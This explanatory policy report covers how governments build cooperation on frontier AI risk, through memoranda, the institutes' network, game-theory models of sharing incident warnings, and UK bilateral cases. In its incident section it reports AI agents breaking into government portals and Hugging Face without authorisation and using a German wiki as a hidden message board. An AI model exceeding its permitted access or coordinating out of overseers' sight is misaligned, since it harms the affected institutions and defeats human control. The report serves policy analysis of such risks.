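# How governments build cooperation on frontier AI risk with states that are not yet partners

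## Which governments already cooperate on frontier AI risk, and which are outside?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these include Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models, but people in almost every country use them or are affected by them. In response, some governments have founded AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). A small group of governments with such institutes compares methods and findings. Most other states cooperate more loosely or very little.

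When officials talk about frontier AI risk, they usually mean misuse, loss of control, or an accident that crosses a border. Misuse covers a person or a state using a model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. The EU's AI Act singles out the most advanced models for "systemic risks" of both kinds, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and loss of human control, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. Accidents across borders have already happened. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to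 VOA, the American state broadcaster. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government whose hospital systems go down may not know at first whether the cause was an accident or a deliberate attack by another state.

### Partners, texts and tracks

A formal partner is a state that has signed an arrangement on AI risk with another state, or that belongs to the same body. Arrangements without legal force count, because almost nothing that governments have signed on frontier AI has legal force. Shared membership of a small body whose institutes work together on testing methods is much better evidence of who works with whom than shared membership of the United Nations, to which nearly every state belongs.

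A government that signs a treaty supports its aims, but it accepts the full set of duties under international law only when it ratifies, which can be years later. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains that signing improves a government's reputation. Even before ratifying, signatories must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

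The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU as having ratified, on 15 May 2026. Pages that describe the treaty as in force since 2025 are wrong. The convention is also less strict about private actors, since each state may choose how to deal with them. This matters for frontier AI because private companies build most of the models. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

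A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what governments or agencies intend to do together, usually without legal obligation. Australia and the UK signed one for their two institutes in May 2026. According to the Australian Government (2026), its aims are to share information on new capabilities and risks, do joint research, and support the wider network of institutes. To distinguish a memorandum from a treaty, British drafters write "participants" instead of "parties".

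Statements of intent commit governments to even less. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers signed in Oslo on 12 November, lists areas in which the two governments will "explore collaboration". Its closing clause states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Norway's government said that the two sides aim to follow it with a memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Governments can therefore move from a statement of intent to a memorandum without ever agreeing a treaty.

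A declaration is a political text that several governments endorse together, often at a summit. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, for instance, leaders made a legally unenforceable promise of closer international cooperation on AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", as quoted in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Some declarations circulate for signature outside the AI summits. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that its sponsors launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to *Great Britain*, a British government text reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer.

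Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, such as the dialogue between the United States and China, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as scientists and retired officials, who can suggest ideas freely because they cannot commit anyone to them. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. Meetings do not always fit these labels. For example, industry leaders and civil society organisations joined government institutes at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

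### The main arrangements compared

The institutes that met in Seoul belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The Network is one of six kinds of arrangement that matter for frontier AI risk.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members do | Does the text bind? | How a state joins |
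|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral memoranda and statements | Two governments at a time. The UK has texts with the US, Canada, Australia, Germany and Norway, among others | Share information on models and risks, compare testing methods, plan joint research | Usually not | It agrees a text with the other government |
| The Network | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | Develop common methods for testing advanced AI and publish guidance | No | Existing members let it in; no treaty lays down a procedure |
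| AI summit series | Governments that the host invites, China among them; the signatories differ from text to text | Negotiate and endorse declarations | No | It accepts an invitation and endorses the text |
| UN bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members in the Dialogue; 40 experts, in a personal capacity, on the Panel | The Panel assesses evidence; governments discuss AI governance in the Dialogue | No | UN membership is enough for the Dialogue; the General Assembly appoints the Panel |
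| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU as signatories; only the EU has ratified (October 2026) | Undertake to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, once in force | It signs and ratifies; a state that took no part in the drafting needs an invitation after entry into force |
| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | Discuss the risks of advanced AI and set up a channel for warnings of serious incidents | No | It cannot; the dialogue has two seats |

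The only arrangement meant to be legally binding is about human rights and the rule of law, and its members do not test models under it. Governments do their technical work on frontier models under non-binding agreements. This work can start quickly, but it lasts only as long as the governments involved want it to.

The agreements in the bilateral row differ greatly in depth. The memorandum between the UK and the US, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises, created a partnership between the two countries' institutes. Under their renewed partnership of October 2026, the UK and Canada plan to pass sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In the Oslo statement, the UK and Norway limit their cooperation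 on AI security to sharing best practices, exchanging knowledge of capabilities and risks, and looking for other ways to cooperate. All three pairs of governments are formal partners, but that doesn't mean each pair shares the same information.

### What it means to be outside

Which states count as outside depends on the row. France has its own seat in the Network and the other 26 EU members are represented through the EU, so 35 states have some representation and 158 UN members have none. Sixteen of those 158, including Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, have signed the Council of Europe convention. That leaves 142 states, nearly three quarters of the UN's membership, with neither. For many of them, the UN is the only standing forum on the list that they can take part in without an invitation.

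China is among the 142, but it has a seat at the UN and has signed summit declarations. Since September 2026 it has also had a direct line of talks with Washington on what the White House prefers to call "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The two powers therefore began their dialogue without the kind of signed arrangement that Britain and Norway have, although the stakes are much higher. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which is very close to the Network's own subject; the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*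 (2026). After a further meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Norway's position is almost the reverse. It has no seat in the Network and, since it is not in the EU, no indirect voice there either, so it has no say when the ten members settle how to test a model. It is otherwise on good terms with those members. It signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened, and its digital minister agreed the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) on the margins of the AI summit in India in February 2026. The Oslo statement with Britain followed in November. In September 2026, Norway and Finland proposed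 that UN members work towards an international institution that could set standards and help with verification, which means checking, rather than trusting, that a state keeps an agreement. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Other states fall in between. Germany is represented in the Network only through the EU, but the AI Security Institute's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* gives it a direct tie to Britain's testers. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, is a full member of the Network but has not signed the Council of Europe convention. India has joined neither, though it hosted the February summit. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in New Delhi on 3 December 2026 that the UK would work with India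 on technical standards and international safeguards for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. He said the two countries could "lead the way", but this cooperation is so far only a stated intention.

States outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can still use some of what its members produce. The Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which advises independent evaluators on how to run and compare tests, is public and expects governments "in the Network and outside of it" to need good measurement. However, in a companion essay that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold data on cyber and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, because publishing it could help an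 attacker. A non-member can therefore learn how to test for a dangerous capability but still have no access to the data that would make the test informative.

Governments that already cooperate are not guaranteed access to the models. Britain coordinates the Network, has a memorandum with the US and has voluntary agreements with the main developers that let AISI test models before deployment. But in a letter it published in September 2026, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said its Mythos 5.1 model was not available to any organisation outside the US. Press reports then said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Narayan later confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister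 says*. Asked about access to frontier systems, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was confident British testers would be able to test the latest models.

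## Why would a government cooperate on AI risk with a state that is not its partner?

An AI incident can start in one country and cause damage in another, so a government wants a warning from whoever sees it first, partner or not. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason in September 2026 for signing the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, writing that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Governments also have good reasons, mostly secrecy and speed, to cooperate with only a few states.

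### The cross-border incidents of 2026

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was using this one internally and had asked it to research medical spending. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in his *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had reached public and non-public files and had written files to an internal server. He knew of no personal information that it had accessed. Far less data was lost than in the 2022 breach at the phone company Optus, which exposed the details of 9.5 million customers. But this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health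 portal* (2026).

Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The other nine days were lost inside the Australian government, before the prime minister's office and the institute found out.

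OpenAI's explanation was that it wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Its agents had also breached the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the health department of Victoria. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the breach a new kind of incident that represents "an emerging global challenge".

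Australia is about as well connected as a government can be in this field, but it got no earlier warning through its ties to the Network, the Five Eyes and Britain. Those ties are with other governments, and a company held the information.

Outside researchers made the German case public. From May, agents used DseWiki, a publicly editable German-language site for programmers, as a message board for other agents, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by agents. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and the researchers saw repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that it could not comment on a report it had not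 seen and that it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report of its own, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026).

American government sites were affected too. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that by late September OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, and expected its review to take months. OpenAI's disclosures do not support Albanese's claim, reported in FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*, that there were dozens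 of cases of agents wrongfully accessing classified information. The company said that most of the activity was routine research on public pages, and that a notification does not in itself mean there was a security incident.

### The case for bringing more states in

A state with fewer connections would probably have done worse than Australia. Albanese could speak directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers less than two weeks after the news broke, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. A small country with little market power can't count on either. It may also have nobody who can verify an email like OpenAI's, which took Services Australia five days. A wider arrangement could at least give every state a named contact and a standard form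 for warnings. The Call for Control similarly asks for shared ways of reporting serious AI safety incidents.

Governments that are already partners also have selfish reasons to cooperate with states outside their group. The agents used DseWiki only as a meeting place. Server logs suggested that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, and the researchers could trace it because those logs were public. Next time, the agents may meet on a private server in a country that has no agreement with any other government. Investigators would then need that country's authorities to preserve the logs or shut the server down.

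Openly released models make non-partner states matter even more. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), anyone can download a copy, run it anywhere and remove its safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could block live internet access in its own research environments, but no company can do that for copies on other people's computers. If a criminal group runs such a copy from a non-partner state, only that state's police can raid it.

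Some outside states clearly want to take part. Of the first 20 countries to sign the Call for Control, eight have no seat in the Network, either directly or through the EU: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Australia's government used the Medicare breach to strengthen its case for signing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach the same week he argued for AI safeguards at the UN. The timing suited him, but the tabled documents support his account of the delay.

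Domestic regulation may prevent some AI incidents, but it doesn't remove the need for diplomacy. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the Hugging Face attack an avoidable failure of security and governance. If he is right, the easiest remedy is better containment at a few companies, which their host governments could require by law. This could prevent incidents with models that a company keeps on its own servers, but it would do little for a state that needs to hear about the next failure or that faces copies of an open model. It also depends on the host government being willing to act. Australia can't write the rules for laboratories in California, and Donald Trump used his UN speech in September to attack calls to slow AI down.

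### The case for a small circle

OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a weakness in a government server that the agency had not yet fixed. If OpenAI had sent the same email to every UN member on 10 September, any of them, or anyone reading their mail, could have exploited the weakness before the agency repaired it. Every extra recipient adds to the risk. If each government had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with ten governments and about 86 per cent with 193. Although the Australian government campaigns for openness, Albanese said that anything touching national security would stay confidential, and Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

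Small groups also agree faster. The ten members of the Network can let specialists settle a testing method among themselves. Each new member brings its own lawyers and secrecy rules, and another veto if the group decides by consensus. The Call for Control had attracted 20 countries and the EU by its launch, but partly because it only asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

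Sharing test methods carries a different risk. A government that tests whether a model can break into computer networks has to write down what counts as success. A rival that obtains the test can train its own model to pass without making it safer. It can also use the test to find which version of its model is best at breaking in. Test results are even more sensitive because they reveal how capable the best models are and where their safeguards fail.

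These reasons strongly support keeping test material and unrepaired weaknesses among a few trusted governments, but they hardly justify failing to tell a state that an agent has been inside its health portal. Only that state needs the warning, and a government can promise such warnings to many states without sending each of them everything. Even a short warning reveals that a laboratory in the sender's country lost control of a model, and a rival may learn how capable the model is. Whether a government sends the warning anyway depends on what it expects in return.

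### A worked example

Suppose two governments, A and B, are not partners. Each knows of an AI incident that could affect the other. Each must decide whether to share or withhold that information without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

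Let p be the probability A assigns to B sharing. A expects 4p from sharing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from withholding. Sharing is better when 4p > p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3. If p is 0.5, A expects 2 from sharing and 2.5 from withholding, so it withholds. If p is 0.8, A expects 3.2 from sharing and 2.8 from withholding, so it shares.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each government does better by sharing if the other shares, because 4 is better than 3, so the only obstacle is the fear of sharing alone. Reassurance is enough to overcome it if each side becomes more than two-thirds confident that the other will share. A could offer that reassurance by sending a minor warning first, naming a contact or signing a memorandum, which would not need to be enforceable.

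The lone withholder's payoff could rise from 3 to 5 if B's warnings reveal weaknesses that A can exploit, while A's silence hides how far its own models have advanced. Withholding would then bring A 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. That is more than 4p for every possible value of p, so A always does better by withholding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments withhold and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both shared. Reassuring A that B will share doesn't help, because A would still get 5 by withholding and only 4 by sharing.

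Checking can change this. Suppose withholding is discovered with probability d, and discovery lowers the withholder's payoff by 4, perhaps because other states stop sending it warnings. A lone withholder's expected payoff is then 5 − 4d. Mutual sharing holds if this is no more than the 4 a state gets by sharing, so d must be at least 1/4. The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of discovery. If the penalty were only 2, d would have to be at least 1/2.

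Trust still matters when d is exactly 1/4, because sharing makes sense only if a government is certain the other will share too. If the penalty also applies when both withhold, sharing is worthwhile once p, A's confidence that B will share, is at least 2 − 4d. When d is 1/3, the required confidence falls to 2/3, the same as in the original game. When d is above 1/2, sharing is worthwhile whatever A believes about B.

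Two governments could face both games at once. A flaw in a public website gives a rival little to exploit, so sharing a warning about it resembles the first game. Sharing a warning about an incident that reveals a new cyber capability looks more like the second. The chance that one government discovers the other has withheld a warning also varies by incident. Outsiders uncovered the German case from traces on the open internet, but an incident that stays inside a laboratory may leave none, and d will then be close to zero unless someone has a right to inspect.

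Among other things, the example leaves out that governments deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each would stop sharing for good once it caught the other withholding, and each values the next round at a fraction w of the present one. A government that withholds gets 5 now and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Mutual sharing then holds without any other penalty if w is at least 1/3 and withholding is always detected.

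The example also assumes that governments have the information. In the Australian case, a company had it first, then one Australian agency held it for days while the country's AI Safety Institute knew nothing about it. A foreign partner waiting for a warning could easily have mistaken that ignorance for bad faith and punished Australia. Governments also have options between sharing and withholding, such as sharing late or leaving out the important part.

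The two governments in the table are also equals, which real governments seldom are. The agents in the Australian and German cases came from an American company. Australia would receive many warnings but have few to send, so a government that hosts AI laboratories may want something else in return for its warnings.

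## How do two governments build a working relationship on AI risk?

Two governments that want to work together on AI risk usually begin with a statement by their ministers or leaders. Their agencies then sign a memorandum, settle how to handle each other's information, exchange staff, test a model together and agree on common standards. Many pairs take these steps out of order, and most stop early. Britain has texts covering AI safety with at least seven other governments, but the posts listed on UK AISI's website show bilateral model tests with only one of them, the United States.

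### What each step needs

A joint statement needs little more than two willing ministers. Germany agreed one with Britain on 30 June 2026 and another with France less than three weeks later, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). An older agreement helps, because the two governments can add AI to it instead of starting from nothing. The German statement with Britain supports a science partnership under a friendship treaty of 2025, and the Norwegian one builds on a strategic partnership of December 2024. When British and Indian ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, they reviewed progress under a general research memorandum from 2023, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK's AI and Online Safety Minister* (2026).

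A memorandum needs an agency on each side to carry it out, though the agency can be very new. Australia signed with Britain while its own institute was "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). In February 2024 Britain's AISI chose Inria, a French public research institute for computer science, as its partner in France. The agreement isn't always called a memorandum. Singapore's agreement with the EU is an "administrative arrangement", according to the Singaporean digital ministry's release *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024). A newcomer can't get past this stage if nobody in its government can understand a test report, or if the government lacks the power to promise much. EU members, for example, can't negotiate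 alone over powers they have handed to the EU. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in the joint statement, which AISI also published, that the cooperation with Britain reflects the competences of the EU AI Office.

Agreeing on rules for shared information is probably the hardest step for a newcomer. The sender has to know who will read a document, how they will store it and whether they will pass it on. Readers of secret material need security clearance, and by long-standing practice a government asks the sender before it shows a secret to a third state. If Canada sends Britain a sensitive report, signing an agreement with Britain doesn't entitle a new partner to see it. Companies can also add limits. The UK and US institutes agreed to share information subject to national laws "and contracts", which presumably include the terms on which developers let them see unreleased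 models.

Staff exchanges need people to spare. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and could lend one without much trouble, but an institute with five would lose a fifth of them. The host also has to clear the visitor, and if it hasn't settled the rules for sharing information, the visitor may not be able to attend the useful meetings.

For a joint test, the institutes need access to a model, computing power and a secure place to run it. None of this is easy, even for AISI, the oldest institute. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it then tightened the security of its tests. A new institute can avoid part of the problem by starting with a model that is already public.

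Common standards come last because two institutes have to compare results before they know which of their methods give matching results. Some governments plan for common standards early. Singapore and Britain, for example, agreed to develop safety testing frameworks together, according to MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*. A state that joins after others have settled on a method can adopt it but will find it hard to change.

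### Britain and the United States

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the two countries' memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's official summary, the two institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, share information and "explore" personnel exchanges. In the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods.

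The first joint results came out seven and a half months later and went further than the memorandum, because the institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, describes "separate but complementary" tests in biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. Each institute used its own questions. For cyber, the British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and the US institute used 40 public ones.

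Their cyber results differed on whether the new model was better than older ones. On the American challenges it solved 32.5 per cent, slightly below the 35 per cent of the best older model. On the British tasks at "apprentice" level, it solved 36 per cent against 29 per cent for the best older model. The American gap was one challenge out of 40, and NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, so the institutes did not necessarily contradict each other. But a minister who read only half of the report could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the new model was better at hacking. Both institutes were able to get round the safeguards. Only the American biology findings were made public, because Britain chose not to publish its own.

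Separate tests let two governments that don't fully trust each other each use their own private questions and compare scores afterwards without sharing the questions. However, the scores are hard to combine.

The institutes' second joint test, in December 2024, covered OpenAI's o1 model's abilities in biology, cyber and software development (NIST, 2024). AISI lists no further test with the American institute alone until July 2026, though the institutes may have tested more models without publishing the results. Between those tests, both governments changed priorities and both institutes changed names, the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

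The two governments also signed a memorandum in September 2025 on a "Technology Prosperity Deal" that covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange talent. However, the memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider economic deal, and either side can withdraw by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date. This tied cooperation between the institutes to a trade negotiation they did not control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US has since signed similar non-binding deals with Japan, South Korea and Sweden, partly to expand American AI exports. A state that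 approaches Washington about AI risk should probably expect to discuss buying American technology too.

The working relationship survived all this. On 23 July 2026 the institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. This time they reported results under both names instead of splitting them by country. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The institutes could test Kimi K3 without an agreement with China because anyone could use the model, but for the comparison they needed American companies' models with their safeguards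 switched off.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the memorandum. By February 2024, two months before the signing, UK AISI had already begun testing models before their release, and developers might have given both institutes access anyway. But by October 2024, UK AISI was listing the memorandum and the start of joint testing together among its achievements. The memorandum's most likely contribution is that the two teams tested the same model at the same time and published together.

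### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada began with computing power. In January 2024, their ministries published a memorandum about it, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (UK government, 2024). They announced a partnership on AI safety four months later.

In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the UK's AI Safety Institute promised to let Canada's institute use its priority access to a British research computing facility for joint work, though Canada had yet to announce the details of its institute. The two governments also said they "will put measures in place" for secondments and would work towards a memorandum on AI safety.

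The UK and Canada deepened their AI security partnership when they renewed it on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work together on "interoperable" security standards, meaning standards close enough that each country can recognise practices that meet the other's. They will also improve how they share information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate.

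By contrast, after more than two years, Britain and Canada are now only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement doesn't mention any secondment or joint test that their two institutes had completed, and the memorandum on AI safety isn't among the earlier texts it builds on. The institutes may have done more than they announced. Judging by the public record, though, Britain and Canada have a more trusted channel for sharing secrets than Britain and the US do, but have published much less testing.

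Newcomers also can't negotiate their way into the intelligence channel. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so Japan, Singapore and Kenya can help write testing methods but can't use the channel that Britain and Canada chose for their sensitive reports. The alliance grew out of decades of shared signals intelligence, and a government can't join it by founding an AI institute. It can negotiate a separate agreement on classified information with each partner, but each partner still decides case by case what to send.

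### Britain and Norway

The Oslo statement of 12 November 2026 shows how a relationship with a state outside the Network starts. The ministers "committed to explore" cooperation in a list of "potential areas", which the Cabinet Office published in full. For AI security they paired AISI with AI Norway, so AISI already has a Norwegian counterpart. For cybersecurity they named Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Norway's National Security Authority.

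Starting with the cyber authorities is sensible because such agencies have cleared staff and secure systems, and Norway, as a NATO member, is used to handling allied secrets. But the statement contains no rules of its own for classified material, and it makes all cooperation subject to each side's laws, policies and "available resources".

The ministers were more ambitious about defence. They want a British defence taskforce and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI to look for opportunities to develop, test and adopt military AI together. The statement names no similar joint project for frontier models. Norway's government hopes a memorandum will follow. Norway could make it more useful than the statement by asking for one specific test on a public model, the same modest promise that Britain and the US began with.

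### How firm are the promises?

Treaty drafters write "shall" when they mean a legal duty. The word doesn't appear in any of the texts compared here, including the official summary of the UK-US memorandum, but the verbs in these texts still differ in strength.

| | UK-US, April 2024 | UK-Canada, May 2024 | UK-Canada, October 2026 | UK-Norway, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | "intend to" | "will" | "will", with "exploring" for some items | "committed to explore" |
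| Information | Intend to share across all their activities | Will create pathways for sharing expertise | Will improve sharing, partly through Five Eyes channels | Explore exchanging knowledge of capabilities and risks |
| Staff | Intend to "explore" exchanges | Will put measures in place for secondments | "Exploring" exchanges | Not mentioned |
| Joint tests of frontier models | Intend to perform at least one | None promised | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations | None promised |
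| Standards | Intend to work with other governments on them | Will exchange information on them | Will collaborate on interoperable ones | Explore ways to reinforce cooperation on them |

Two cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a newcomer would do better to ask for one specific activity than for a firmer verb, such as "will" instead of "intend". Britain and the US said only that they "intend" to run at least one joint test on a public model, and they ran several. Britain and Canada said they "will" arrange secondments, but were still exploring them in 2026. The promise of a test was easy to check because it specified a minimum number and what would be tested, whereas nobody could say exactly when Britain and Canada had failed to "put measures in place".

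Press releases are a poor guide to what governments agreed. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described the institutes as working "seamlessly" through "expert personnel exchanges", but the official summary said they only intended to explore such exchanges. AISI's announcement added that the institutes would share access to models, which the summary doesn't mention.

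### Relationships that begin with computing or research

India and Japan have moved quickly, although India is outside the Network. Their foreign ministers agreed in January 2026 to set up an AI dialogue, and officials held the first round in Mumbai and Bengaluru in April. Days before a leaders' summit in July, two ministries signed a memorandum that would give India access to a Japanese supercomputer, The Week (2026) reports. The leaders then agreed to continue the dialogue, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists international AI governance and safety first among its priority areas.

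In this case, the leaders' text came last, after officials had produced some results. India was promised a supercomputer before the two countries agreed what to do about safety, much as Canada got a share of British computing power before its institute was running. An offer like this gives a newcomer a reason to keep meeting, but it could also mean that officials never get to discussing safety. The first rounds of the dialogue won't show which of these happens.

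Kenya and Britain expect their research partnership to include work on AI standards and on a definition of AI safety that suits Kenya and its region, according to *Kenya-UK partnership on emerging technologies*, an account by ACTS, a Nairobi research centre that takes part. The partnership is also meant to support a Kenyan institute for emerging technology, which could give Britain a stronger counterpart to work with. Even if the two countries agree on a definition, they will still be a long way from agreeing on a test. But if two governments mean different things by "safety", finding out before they design the tests will save work.

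### Agreements with AI companies

Governments also sign memoranda with the companies that build the models. In June 2026, South Korea's AI safety institute agreed with OpenAI to work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and to exchange technical information, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). They also plan an assessment suited to the Korean language and society, about which the institute knows things that OpenAI may not. The two sides still had to settle the details at a working-level meeting.

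Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic around the start of April 2026, nearly two months before its memorandum with Britain. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* reports that the company will share what it learns about its models' capabilities and take part in joint safety evaluations with Australia's institute. Such an agreement is tempting for a new institute because a company can give testers direct access to a model, whereas a foreign government can usually offer only advice on how to test it.

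Agreements with companies can't replace ties between states. Each covers one company, so Australia's deal with Anthropic did not oblige OpenAI to warn anyone about the Medicare breach. A company also can't share another state's intelligence or send police to raid a server. And its own government can limit what it offers abroad, as the White House reportedly did when it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. In Washington, CAISI has already renegotiated earlier partnerships with developers to follow directives from the commerce secretary, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI build on those partnerships, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

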